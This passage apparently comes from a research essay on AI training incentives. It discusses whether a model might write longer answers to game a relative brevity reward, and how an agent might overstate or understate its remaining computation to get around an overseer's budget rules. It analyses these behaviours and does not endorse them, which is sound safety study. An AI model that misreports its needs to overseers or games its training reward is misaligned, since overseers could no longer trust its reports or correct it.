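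All of this depends on the agent caring about later rounds, and current training methods may not produce that. ACOER, the method that Lee and colleagues use to shorten a model's reasoning, compares the length of each correct answer with the recent average for correct answers. Short answers now therefore make the brevity bonus harder to earn later, which creates a ratchet. But training scores each answer separately, and the reward has no term for later steps. A model would have a reason to write longer answers now only if it had come to care about its future training.

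An agent's gain from hiding computation also depends on what the overseer does with the reported figure. If the overseer cuts unused budgets, the agent has a reason to overstate its needs. If the overseer cancels any job with more than 50 units of work left, an agent with 70 units left has a reason to understate them. The overseer usually knows its own rule, so it can at least work out whether the answer is more likely to be too high or too low.
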